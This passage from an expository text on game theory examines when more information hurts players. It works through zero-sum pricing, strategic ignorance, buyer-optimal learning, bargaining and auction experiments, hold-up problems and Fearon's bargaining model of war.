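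Wheeler traces such losses to a failure of act-state independence, the assumption that a person's choice does not affect how likely each state of the world is. In games, one player's informed choice can change the odds that the other player assigns to the states. If Clara says red without having seen the card, David still gives red even odds, but if he knows that she has seen it, he becomes certain that the card is red.

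This diagnosis fits the card game exactly, but it must be broadened to cover Wheeler's own example of Ann and Ben. Ann chose before she saw anything Ben did, and she still thought the coin was equally likely to have landed either way, but the odds that Ben would take the moderate option had changed. The diagnosis applies to all these games only if a "state of the world" includes what the other players will do.

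Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, had already described the problem this broadly, counting competitors' strategies among the states of nature. He pointed out that these strategies may change when a competitor learns that someone is running an experiment, then showed that this does no harm in strictly competitive games.

### Why information is safe when one side's gain is the other's loss

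In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The players' choices don't change if their payoffs add up to another fixed total, or to a total that depends on chance but not on what they do. In Ponssard's example, two firms set prices for a new product. The leader goes first, and its rival sees the leader's price before responding. The market is equally likely to be good or bad. In the table, the leader's payoff comes first in each pair. The two payoffs add up to 6 in a bad market and 9 in a good one, whatever the prices.

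| Leader's price | Bad market, rival low | Bad market, rival high | Good market, rival low | Good market, rival high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 5, 4 | 6, 3 |
| High | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 5 | 7, 2 |

If neither firm knows the state of the market, the rival does best by setting the opposite price to the leader's. The leader then gets 3.5 on average, whichever price it chooses.

Suppose the leader commissions a market study, and the rival knows about the study but not its result. The leader's obvious strategy is to set a low price in a good market and a high price in a bad one, but the rival can then infer the result from the price. The rival does best by copying that price, and the leader gets 5 in a good market and 2 in a bad one. The leader's average is 3.5, no more than it would get without the study.

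If the leader expects the rival to copy, it can do better by reversing its prices, earning 7 in a good market and 5 in a bad one. A rival that expects this would stop copying, and so on without end. In Ponssard's solution, the leader chooses partly at random, setting the low price with probability 8/11 in a good market and the high price with probability 9/11 in a bad one. The rival can then infer only that the market is good with probability 4/5 after a low price, and bad with probability 3/4 after a high price. At exactly these odds, the rival does equally well with either response.

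The leader's average rises to 4.05, so the study is worth about 0.55. To get this much, the leader has to discard part of what it learned from the study. Ponssard described this as going back into partial ignorance, because the informed competitor "knows too much to make it public."

| Who knows the state of the market | Leader's average | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.5 | 4 |
| Leader, and the rival does not suspect it | 4.5 | 3 |
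| Leader, and the rival knows it | 4.05 | 3.45 |
| Both | 3.5 | 4 |

Secrecy is still an advantage here, but the leader never does worse than it would without the study. In a zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium payoff is the most she can guarantee herself. An informed player can still use her old strategy and guarantee herself the old payoff. Her opponent may learn that she is informed, but he was already trying to minimise her payoff, since her losses are his gains.

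The card game becomes safe in the same way if Clara and David's winnings always total 50, so that they get 25 each when both are right or both are wrong, and a lone correct guesser still gets 50. Clara then gets 25 on average whether or not she openly looks at the card. She could lose 24 by looking in the original game only because David's best response to an informed Clara eliminated most of the winnings.

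Later work extended this result. In *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) studied two opponents who play a zero-sum game many times, when only one of them receives a signal about which game it is. They proved that one signal is better than another for that player, whatever the payoffs, exactly when it is more informative in Blackwell's sense. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) credits the economist Pęski with a complete ranking of information structures for zero-sum games with finitely many states. It contrasts these games with others, where more information can hurt some or even all of the players.

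The guarantee also requires the players to start with the same beliefs. Bassan and colleagues found that even a small departure from that condition, or from the zero-sum condition, can make players refuse information. Suppose Clara is 80 per cent sure that the card is red and David is 80 per cent sure that it is black. They can bet 100 on it at even odds, and either may decline. Money only changes hands, so the game is zero-sum, and each expects to win 60 on average. But if David sees Clara look at the card, he knows that she will bet only if it is red, so he declines and she misses out on the 60 she expected to win.

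### When everyone gains, and who can exploit the other cases

Most dealings between people are not zero-sum, so it is useful to know when information is safe in other games. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) found a condition under which information benefits everyone. The condition is that, once the players have the information, one feasible combination of payoffs is best for every player. Some equilibrium then gives them those payoffs, and nobody does better in any equilibrium of the same game with coarser information. A person deciding alone always meets the condition, so Blackwell's result is a special case.

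The version of the card game in which both players win 50 if both are right meets this condition, because neither can do better. The original game does not meet it, because when the card is visible, Clara's best feasible result is 50 for her and nothing for David, and David's best is the reverse.

The condition is demanding because it requires the players to agree on the best outcome. Bassan and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any set of feasible payoffs (with straight edges and no dents) in which the players disagree about the best point, there is a game with exactly those payoffs, and a coarser information structure, in which one player strictly prefers some equilibrium without the extra information to every equilibrium with it. We can therefore rule out harm from extra information using the feasible payoffs alone only if the players agree on the best outcome, although not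 every game with a conflict of interest produces such harm.

An outsider who holds the information can exploit the players' fear of it. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied such an outsider, called the maven, who does not play the game but knows something that matters to the players and can choose what to tell them. Kamien and colleagues defined the maven's power as the set of outcomes he can make the only equilibrium by passing on information, and derived a formula for what his information is worth to him.

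In the card game, a maven who has seen the card can bring about any of these results:

| What the maven does openly | Clara's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody | 25 | 25 |
| Tells Clara | 1 | 1 |
| Tells David | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| Tells both | 1 | 1 |

If the maven threatens to announce the colour to both players, each would pay up to 24 to keep him quiet. David would pay very little to be told the colour himself, whereas Clara would pay up to 24.5 to stop him from being told. The maven can therefore earn far more by charging to stay quiet than by selling the information.

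A player can partly protect herself by visibly refusing to listen. If Clara can leave the room before the maven tells her the colour, and David sees her go, she keeps her 25. Taneva and Wiseman (2022), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, study players who can choose in this way not to observe a signal. Leaving would not help Clara against a maven who tells David, because that harm does not depend on what she knows.

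Clara's refusal resembles the commitments Schelling described, and Gossner (2010) proved in *Ability and knowledge* that the resemblance is exact. If Clara cannot see the card, she has two strategies, to say red or to say black. If she can see it, she has four, because she can also name the colour she sees or the opposite colour. More knowledge therefore gives a player more strategies.

Gossner also proved the converse, that whenever some players have more strategies in one game than in another, a theorist can describe the difference as a difference in what those players know. Schelling's house buyer made himself better off by giving up the option of paying more than $16,000. A theorist could use Gossner's result to rewrite that game as one in which the buyer gains by being less informed. Both knowledge and freedom of action can hurt a player because other people respond to what she is able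 to do.

### Harm in almost any game

Bertschinger and colleagues reach a conclusion that looks much stronger. They prove that, unless the allowed changes are restricted, almost every game has a negative value of information for some small change in what a player observes. They measure information by a single number, the average amount by which a signal raises the logarithm of the probability that a player gives to the truth. This number can increase in many ways, some of which hurt the player.

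Suppose Clara has two noisy sources. One more unit of information from the first would add 3 to her expected payoff, and one more unit from the second would add 1. If the first source gets worse by one unit and the second improves by two, she has one more unit of information in total, but her expected payoff falls by 1. Almost any game allows a change like this, because it is impossible only when the two sources are equally useful per unit.

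But this example does not depend on an opponent. A man choosing grapes would also be worse off if he lost a good test of their quality and got a longer weather report instead. The report is not more informative by Blackwell's definition, because adding noise to it could not reproduce the test. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about strategic harm than it first appears. Bertschinger and colleagues address games more directly when they study changes that leave every player with less information and a higher expected payoff.

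*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) is mainly about games where extra information is safe, but it also contains an example in which telling everybody the value of a random number makes every member of both teams worse off. The number does not depend on anything the players do, and they all learn it before acting.

Better information may make some people worse off even when they don't affect each other's payoffs. In models of social learning, people make the same kind of decision one after another, and each can learn from earlier choices. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) examines when one kind of signal is better than another for everyone in the line, in every decision problem and every equilibrium. The signal must be more informative in Blackwell's sense, because the first person decides alone. That is not enough, because later people also depend on what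 they can infer from earlier choices, so a signal that is better for the first person can leave someone further back worse off.

### Partial knowledge

The maven in the card game can sell Clara an imperfect tip that is worth more to her than the truth. Suppose he openly gives her a tip that is right most of the time, and David knows how reliable it is. David will repeat the colour she names only if the tip is right with a probability above 50/51. Below that, he contradicts her, and Clara gets 50 whenever the tip is right.

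| Reliability of the tip | Clara's average | David's average | Value of the tip to Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 98% | 49 | 1 | 24 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 | −24.01 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | −24 |

Better information helps Clara up to a reliability of about 98 per cent, even though David knows that she has it. With one more percentage point, she loses almost everything. Whether known information helps or hurts can thus depend on the amount, and comparing only full knowledge with none would miss the best case.

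Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, found how much information is best for a buyer who faces a single seller. In their main example, the good is worth between 0 and 1 to the buyer, with every value equally likely, and costs the seller nothing. The buyer sees a signal about its value. The seller knows what kind of signal the buyer sees but not what she learns from it, and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

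A buyer who learns nothing will pay up to the average value, 0.5, so the seller charges 0.5 and takes the whole gain. A buyer who learns the exact value will buy at price *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so the seller maximises *p*(1 − *p*) and again charges 0.5. The informed buyer buys half the time and gains 0.125 on average.

She does better even if she learns only whether the good is worth more than 0.62. Her estimate is then either 0.31 or 0.81. If the seller charges 0.81, he sells 38 per cent of the time and earns about 0.308 on average. If he charges 0.31, he always sells and earns 0.31. So he charges 0.31, and she gains 0.19 on average.

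Roesler and Szentes extended this idea to find the best possible signal for the buyer. It gives the buyer estimates between about 0.2 and 0.87, spread out so that the chance of a sale at any price *p* in that range is about 0.2/*p*. The seller then earns about 0.2 at any price in that range, so he has no reason to charge more than the lowest.

| What the buyer learns | Price | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average profit |
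|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whether the value is above 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| The best signal for her | about 0.2 | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |
| The exact value | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

At the price of 0.2 she always buys, whatever signal she received, and she sometimes pays more than the good turns out to be worth. The signal doesn't improve her decision. It helps her only because the seller fears losing the sale if he charges more. The grape buyer, by contrast, benefited from information only because it changed what he bought.

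Like Schelling's visible ignorance, the best signal works only if the seller can count on the buyer to learn exactly what it reveals. Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021), in *Learning Before Trading*, studied a buyer who chooses her signal in private and pays more for a more informative one. If learning is free, there are several equilibria, and the buyer and seller rank them the same way. As the cost of learning shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the worst of these equilibria for both.

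Extra information sometimes stops being useful. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, let one player pay an "oracle" for a chance to see the other's move. The oracle either reveals the move correctly or stays silent, and a higher payment makes it more likely to answer. In one of their games, David secretly picks a stake of 1, 2 or 4, and Clara tries to name it. If she is right, he pays her the stake. Otherwise, nobody pays. Without the oracle, David picks 1 four times in seven, 2 twice in seven and 4 once in seven, and Clara wins 4/7, or about 0.57, on average.

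Suppose first that Clara has a given chance of seeing the stake, and David knows the chance. As that chance rises from zero to 20 per cent, her average winnings rise from 0.57 to 0.8. David then stops picking 4 because it is too risky. As the chance rises from 20 to 50 per cent, her winnings grow more slowly, from 0.8 to 1, and at 50 per cent he stops picking 2 as well. From then on he always picks 1, Clara always names it, and she wins 1 whether or not she sees the stake.

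When Clara has to pay the oracle for a chance of an answer, David does not see how much she has paid, but he can work out what is worth buying at the oracle's prices. Young and Belmonte found that as information gets cheaper, the game alternates between price ranges in which Clara buys a higher chance and ranges in which she stays at 20 or 50 per cent while David moves towards safer stakes. In the card game, knowing more lowers her winnings once her chance passes 98 per cent. That does not happen past the thresholds here, because this game is zero-sum apart from her payment to the oracle.

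All these cases compare the same player with more and with less information. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, instead compared two players in the same game and found that the better-informed one can earn less. Two investors, here called Ines and Jon, each decide whether to put money into a project. If both invest, each earns the project's return. If only one invests, that investor earns the return minus 1. An investor who stays out earns nothing. In one version of their example, the return is −1, 0.75 or 2, each with probability 1/3.

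Ines knows the return exactly. Jon gets only a report of "good" or "bad". The report is always bad if the return is −1 and always good if the return is 2. If the return is 0.75, the report is equally likely to be good or bad.

Ines will stay out if the return is −1 and invest if it is 2, whatever Jon does. After a bad report, the return is −1 with probability 2/3, so Jon stays out. After a good report, it is 2 with probability 2/3, so he invests. If the return is 0.75, Jon is therefore equally likely to invest or stay out. Ines would earn 0.75 by investing alongside him and lose 0.25 by investing alone, for an average gain of 0.25, so she invests.

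| Project's return | Ines's average, knowing the return | Jon's average, with only a report |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overall | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Jon earns more because he never invests alone. When his report is good, he knows that Ines will invest too. Ines knows everything about the project, but in the one case where she needs to know what Jon will do, she can only toss a coin. Awaya and Krishna distinguish fundamental uncertainty, which concerns the facts that determine payoffs, from strategic uncertainty, which concerns what the other players will do.

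They proved that the same ranking can occur when returns vary continuously, provided that Jon's report switches from bad to good fairly sharply at a return between 0.5 and 1. Ines then invests more boldly than Jon and is more often left to invest alone. If the switch comes below 0.5, she is more cautious than Jon and earns more than he does.

As Awaya and Krishna point out, this differs from the negative value of information. Ines would be much worse off if she knew nothing about the return, because she would always invest and earn only 0.08 on average. If she could see Jon's report as well as the return, she would stay out of the 0.75 project whenever he was going to, and her average would rise to 0.79, the same as his.

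## 1982 onward: laboratory tests of whether knowing more hurts people

The examples so far assume that everyone works out their best choice and expects others to do the same. Real people might not foresee how others will respond to what they know, and they might care about fairness as well as money. Experimenters have therefore paid volunteers to play such games, to see whether information lowers earnings and whether people turn it down when it does.

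### Bargainers who know each other's prizes

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose knowledge affects a negotiation. Two people at separate computer terminals had a fixed time to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they did not agree in time, neither got anything. Each player knew his own prize, but only some knew the other's.

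Under the standard theory of the time, this knowledge should make no difference. Both players want as many tickets as possible, whatever the prizes are, so the theory predicts an equal split and no failures to agree. But someone who knows both prizes can also see a case for giving 80 tickets to the $5 player and 20 to the $20 player, since each would then expect $4 on average.

Roth and Murnighan also varied whether the players knew who knew what. In half the conditions, the instructions told both players this. In the other half, the instructions told each player only that the other might or might not know his prize. The table shows the share of pairs that failed to agree, as reported in *Nash Bargaining*, a Stanford University lecture on these experiments.

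| Who knew both prizes | Failures when this was common knowledge | Failures when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

The failure rate was highest when only the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player was unsure whether the $5 player knew them. A likely reason is that the $20 player could not tell whether an opponent who demanded more than half the tickets knew both prizes or was bluffing.

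Crawford (2013) reports in *Behavioural Economics* that agreements clustered around 50 tickets each when the $5 player did not know both prizes. When he knew both, agreements moved more than halfway towards the 80–20 division, so he got at least 65 tickets on average. The next table uses 65 as his share and counts each failure to agree as zero, to estimate roughly what his knowledge was worth.

| What the $5 player knew | His average, in tickets | The $20 player's average |
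|---|---|---|
| Only his own prize, and this was common knowledge | 43 | 43 |
| Both prizes, and this was common knowledge | 53 | 28 |
| Only his own prize, and this was not common knowledge | 46 | 46 |
| Both prizes, and this was not common knowledge | 44 | 23 |

The $5 player's knowledge gained him about 10 tickets when the other player knew he had it, and little or nothing when the other player was unsure. It gave him an argument for a larger share, which was more convincing if the other player knew he was informed. Clara, by contrast, lost by openly looking at the card because David then copied her.

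The $5 player therefore did not benefit when both players knew that only the $20 player was fully informed. The $20 player usually refused to reveal his prize. Many $5 players complained in their messages that this was unfair, but most settled for 50 tickets.

Crawford describes Roth's later suggestion that the failures occur because both divisions seem reasonable, so each player has to guess which one the other will insist on. In the model's equilibrium, the $5 player demands 80 tickets with probability 0.6 and otherwise 50, while the $20 player demands 50 with probability 0.375 and otherwise 20. They fail to agree when both make the larger demand, which happens 22.5 per cent of the time. When both players knew the prizes, the actual failure rates were 17 and 26 per cent. However, a later, larger experiment showed that the model does not fully explain how failure rates vary.

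Another experiment in the series supports the idea that fairness matters, because knowing the other player's prize affected agreements only when it supported an argument about money. The prizes were in chips, which each player could later exchange privately for money. Players who knew each other's chip prizes but not what the chips were worth agreed on roughly equal numbers of tickets. Players who knew the money values often did not, although the strategies and the payoffs in tickets were the same.

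### Bidders who would rather know

In theory, some information hurts everyone who receives it. Suppose two people bid in secret for something each values at 100 rand, and the higher bidder gets it at the price he bid. If both know that they value it equally, neither can expect to win with a bid of 90, because the other would do better to bid 91. They therefore bid about 100 and earn nothing. If neither knows the other's valuation, both have reason to bid less and hope to win at a profit.

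Jamison and Karlan (2005), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, tested this with 246 undergraduates in Durban, South Africa. Each student bid against the same opponent in all eight auctions. The two students' valuations were identical in four auctions and slightly different in the other four. In some pairs both students knew both valuations, and in others each student knew only their own.

Students who knew only their own valuation bid 2.93 rand less on average and earned 1.18 rand more per auction. The extra earnings were worth about 15 US cents per auction, or $1.21 over the eight auctions. The average student won $5.50, about a third of a typical student's daily wage.

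Jamison and Karlan then asked the students which rules they wanted for eight more auctions, and 116 of them (47 per cent) chose to have both valuations revealed. This rule would inform their opponents as well as themselves, so the auction resembles Hirshleifer's public forecast more than Clara's look at the card.

Some of them may not have been making a mistake. Revealing the valuations hurts bidders when the valuations are close together, but someone who values the item far more than his rival would like to know it, because he could then win with a low bid. Students who had seen only their own valuations could not have known that the two were always close. But students who had seen both valuations, and so had the best evidence that this information was harmful, were more likely to choose to see them again.

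The result was also weaker in the second set of auctions. Students who knew only their own valuation earned slightly less than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jamison and Karlan suggest that students who had seen both valuations earlier remembered how close they were and kept bidding high.

They also considered whether some people dislike not knowing the odds. In a survey of 169 students at Northwestern University in the United States, 30 consistently preferred to draw from an urn with known proportions of red and black marbles. Of those 30, 80 per cent wanted both valuations revealed in a hypothetical auction, compared with 64 per cent of the other students. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level and most people in both groups wanted the information.

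### Second movers who decline to look

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) let people choose not to see another player's move, a choice firm 2 would have liked to have about firm 1's output. Two players each demanded a share of 100 points. If the demands added up to 100 or less, each player got what he had asked for. Otherwise, both got nothing. Before the first player made his demand, the second player decided whether he would see it before making his own.

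If the second player is going to look, the first can demand 99 points and leave him 1, which is better than nothing. If the first player knows that the second won't look, the two are in effect choosing at the same time, and an equal split is the natural result. The second player should therefore decline to look if the first can see him decline, and look if his choice is hidden.

The experiment had 254 participants in Copenhagen, who played 15 rounds of one of four versions of the game, with a new random partner each round. When the first player could see whether the second player chose to look, fewer than 40 per cent of second players declined to look in the early rounds, but more than 85 per cent declined towards the end. The average over all rounds was 71 per cent. When the choice was hidden, about 82 per cent looked, and most did so from the start.

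| Second player's choice | First player's demand | Second player's demand | First player's earnings | Second player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly declined to look | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Publicly looked | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Privately declined to look | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Privately looked | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Second players who publicly looked earned 15 points less than those who publicly declined. When the choice was private, those who looked earned 12 points more than those who declined. Players chose whether to look, so part of each difference may reflect the kind of person who made each choice. But in another version, where all second players had to look and everyone knew it, they earned 34.6 points, about 12 less than those who publicly declined when they had the choice.

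The loss was much smaller than the theory predicts, because first players did not dare to demand 99 points and risk a refusal. When every second player had to look, about 22 per cent of those who saw a demand for 65 points asked for more than the remaining 35, so both players got nothing. When the demand was 80, 70 per cent asked for more than the remaining 20. Because of these refusals, first players earned no more from an opponent who publicly looked than from one who declined, so almost all of the second player's loss went to neither player.

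Being able to look in private did not help second players overall, because first players expected them to look and demanded about 60 points anyway. Second players averaged about 31 points when their choice was hidden and 42 when it was visible. Like the owner of the used car, they had trouble because they could not prove their ignorance.

People seem to find this harder to learn when the game is more like the one with the two firms. Poulsen and Roos discuss an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann in which two firms could each choose their output early or wait. Choosing early was always better, but a substantial share of participants waited, and this share fell only slowly. They may have learned slowly because they also had to work out how the firms' outputs affected profits, which is harder than dividing 100 points.

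### Ignorance as an excuse

In the Copenhagen game, the missing information was what the other player had done. The economists Conrads and Irlenbusch studied people who could avoid learning how their own offer would affect someone else. In *Strategic ignorance in bargaining*, a proposer chose between two offers, and a responder could accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Option A always paid the proposer €6. In half the cases, it was also better for the responder than option B. In the other half, their interests conflicted because option A paid the responder only €1, while option B divided the money almost equally.

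The responder always knew which case it was. When the interests conflicted and the proposer knew it, 9 out of 16 proposers offered option A, and 11 out of 16 responders were willing to accept it. When the proposer could not know, 15 out of 16 proposers offered it, and 15 out of 16 responders were willing to accept it. If both players cared only about money, the proposer's knowledge should have made no difference, because the responder would accept €1.

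At these acceptance rates, offering option A in a conflict earned an informed proposer €4.13 on average and an uninformed one €5.63. This supports Schelling's claim that visible ignorance can help a bargainer, but for a different reason than in his house buyer example. The responder could see the offer and still refuse it, but he seems to have been more forgiving when the proposer could not have known that it was bad for him.

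In three further versions, the proposer could choose whether to find out. The table shows how often responders accepted option A when interests conflicted.

| What the responder could see | Proposers who chose not to find out | Accepted from an informed proposer | Accepted from an ignorant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the proposer knew, and that this was her choice | 24% | 14 of 35 (40%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
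| Whether the proposer knew, but not whether any ignorance was her choice | 24% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Nothing about what the proposer knew | 12% | 8 of 16 (50%), whether informed or not | |

In the second version, attempts to find out failed half the time, so a proposer could be ignorant without meaning to be. Responders were most forgiving in that version, but the groups were small. The difference between 40 and 68 per cent was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and that between 40 and 58 per cent was not significant.

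About three-quarters of the proposers did find out, even when the responder could see their choice. Most of them were not trying to get the most money, since only 3 of the 35 who discovered a conflict in the first version offered option A. The proposers who stayed ignorant were more likely to expect the tactic to work. In the first version, 19 of those 23 thought a responder would accept option A from an ignorant proposer, compared with 26 of the 72 who found out.

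Some people may also stay ignorant to spare their own conscience. When the responder could not see their choice, 12 per cent stayed ignorant, and they could not have been doing so to influence him. The rate was higher when he could see the choice, which suggests that some people did stay ignorant to influence him.

Conrads and Irlenbusch also describe an experiment by Poulsen and Tan in which a responder first stated the smallest offer he would accept, and the proposer could look at this figure before making an offer. Proposers who looked offered exactly that amount. But responders set higher minimums when proposers could look, so being able to look could hurt the proposer.

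### The hold-up problem

Ignorance can also matter before bargaining starts. A hold-up problem arises when someone must invest in a relationship before agreeing on a price and fears that the other side will then take the benefit. Sloof's *Price-setting power vs. private information* (2008) uses a simple model in which a buyer can lose by knowing too much about a seller.

The seller's product is worth 4,000 to the buyer, plus 100 for each unit the seller invests in it. Investing *I* units costs the seller *I*², so the best investment for the two of them together is 50 units, which adds 5,000 to the value and costs 2,500. After the seller invests, the buyer names a price. If the seller refuses it, he can sell elsewhere for 0 or 4,000 with equal probability.

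If the buyer can see how much the seller would get elsewhere, she offers exactly that. He gains nothing from investing, so he invests nothing. The product is then worth 4,000 to her and she pays 2,000 on average, so each earns 2,000.

If the buyer cannot see the seller's alternative, she must either offer 0 and lose the product half the time, or offer 4,000 and be sure of getting it. Once the seller has invested 40 units, the product is valuable enough to make 4,000 a sensible offer. He therefore invests 40 units at a cost of 1,600 and earns 2,400. She pays 4,000 for a product worth 8,000, and so earns 4,000. If she knew his alternative, she would earn 2,000 less and he would earn 400 less.

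Sloof tested this model and several variants on 160 students in Amsterdam and found that private information did not change how much they invested. They did invest more when they could set the price. Sloof found the results roughly consistent with a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes. A buyer who wants to be fair will not take everything she can, so the seller benefits less from her ignorance.

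Another possible remedy is to hide the investment. The economist Faruk Gul showed in 2001 that the hold-up problem disappears if the other side cannot see the investment and makes frequent repeated offers. Sloof and colleagues tested a simpler version in *Does making specific investments unobservable boost investment incentives?* (2007). When the investment was visible, the other player decided how to divide the proceeds, so a selfish investor should have expected no return and invested nothing. When it was hidden, only the investor knew how much there was to divide, and theory predicted that some people would invest.

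Hiding the investment from the other player led people to invest more when investing was expensive and fairness alone gave them little reason to invest. When fairness was a stronger motive, hiding the investment did not increase it. This may be because people invest expecting the other player to reward their generosity, and she cannot reward an investment she cannot see.

### Whether people can ignore or refuse information

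Savage's argument that information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker assumes that the decision-maker is free to ignore it. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, found that people do not always use this freedom when it would help. Two players who could not communicate each claimed one or both of two discs on a table. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some games, each player had a different disc closer to them, so both could easily follow the rule "take the closer one".

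The rule works less well if both players know that they want the same disc, for example if each values it at £11 and the other disc at £10. Isoni and colleagues expected players to follow the rule more often if they did not know each other's values. But players who knew only their own values coordinated no better than players who knew that they wanted the same disc, and possibly worse. They found their own values hard to disregard, even though these could not help them coordinate. The rule worked better when neither player knew any exact values, though still not as well as when both knew that their interests did not conflict.

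Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, tested whether people will refuse free information. They showed each pair of participants two games and asked each person whether they wanted to learn which one they would play. The other player heard this choice before the game began. In one pair of games the players' interests aligned, in another they conflicted, and a third pair contained one game of each kind.

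Ben, who was trustworthy only while he did not know how a coin had landed, would face a similar choice if the coin decided which of the two games was played. He would do better to refuse the information in front of Ann. Participants in the study by Kandel and colleagues recognised that staying uninformed could make the other player more cooperative, and their tendency to refuse information matched what theory predicts for rational players.

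This result is more favourable than the one in Durban, where almost half the bidders asked for information that lowered their profits. Practice probably helps. In Copenhagen, second players became more likely to decline to look once declining had earned them more, and most did so only after several rounds. They played a simple game for about $31 each, including a fee for turning up, and saw the result after every round. Someone negotiating the sale of a house or a company may get only one attempt, with far more to lose.

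## 1995 to 2026: does learning about an opponent make a bargain likelier than a war?

Players who fail to agree in an experiment lose a few dollars, but governments that fail to agree may go to war, where both sides suffer losses whoever wins. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who understand this do not settle in advance.

In his example, two countries have to divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

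More generally, suppose country A would win a war over a prize of 1 with probability *p*, and that war costs A *a* and B *b*. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. The divisions between these limits form the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it exists whenever war is costly, even if one side is much stronger. War is then a costly conflict, an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have reached.

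The argument assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne, seem indivisible, and a dispute over the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. But countries can pay each other, trade one issue for another, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argued that wars over indivisible prizes are commitment problems, because a lottery would settle the dispute if the winner could trust the loser to accept the result.

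Fearon concluded that rational leaders fight either because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain or because they have private information and an incentive to misstate it. Private information here means a fact about strength, costs or aims that only one side knows.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey had already argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. If each side in the $100 example is sure it will win, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. But rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so rational leaders who disagree must have different information. If they pooled it, they could find a bargain that both prefer to war. This is the main argument that better information brings peace.

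### One offer, three information structures

Whether information makes peace more likely depends on who gets it. Suppose a proposer offers a receiver a share of a prize worth 1, and the receiver either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize, but fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The receiver's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything between 0.3 and 0.7.

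If neither side knows the chance, the receiver expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war and accepts any offer of at least 0.4. The proposer offers exactly 0.4 and keeps 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 it expects from war, so the two sides settle peacefully.

Now suppose the receiver knows its chance of winning, and the proposer knows that it does. The receiver's payoff from war is then between 0.2 and 0.6, and it accepts an offer *x* only if *x* is at least that payoff. The probability that it accepts is (*x* − 0.2)/0.4.

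To find the best offer, suppose the proposer raises *x* by a tiny amount *e*. This has two effects:

- It pays *e* more to every receiver that would have accepted anyway, which costs it *e*(*x* − 0.2)/0.4 on average.
- It avoids war with receivers that were just too strong to accept before. The chance of meeting one is *e*/0.4, and avoiding war with it saves the proposer 0.2. This is the two sides' costs combined, because such a receiver gets no more from the deal than from fighting.

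The two effects balance when *x* − 0.2 = 0.2, so the best offer is still 0.4. But half of all receivers now know they would get more than 0.4 by fighting, so they refuse. The proposer gets 0.6 if the receiver accepts and 0.3 on average if they fight. The receiver gets 0.4 if it accepts and 0.5 on average if they fight. Each side therefore gets 0.45 overall.

If both sides know the chance, the proposer offers each receiver exactly its war payoff and there is peace again.

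| Who knows the receiver's chance of winning | Offer | Risk of war | Proposer's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Receiver only | 0.4 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

So war comes from the difference in knowledge. The proposer is equally ignorant in the first two rows, but it risks war only in the second. If it then learns what the receiver knows, the risk of war falls from 50 per cent to zero. But if both sides start out ignorant and only the receiver becomes informed, the risk rises from zero to 50 per cent.

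The receiver's knowledge raises the receiver's payoff by 0.05 and lowers the proposer's by 0.15. Together they lose 0.1, half of their combined loss from a war.

### Why the receiver cannot just say how strong it is

A receiver has no reason to share what it knows in this game. A strong receiver gets its war payoff whether it fights or proves its strength, because the proposer would offer no more than that. A weak receiver would get less than 0.4 if the proposer knew it was weak.

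Even a receiver that wanted to be honest would have trouble convincing the proposer. If the proposer offered more to receivers that claimed to be strong, they would all claim it, and the claim would tell the proposer nothing. Fearon proved that announcements that cost nothing leave the risk of war unchanged, unless the proposer chooses its demands at random. (Researchers have since asked whether AI agents could disclose such facts in a form that others can check.)

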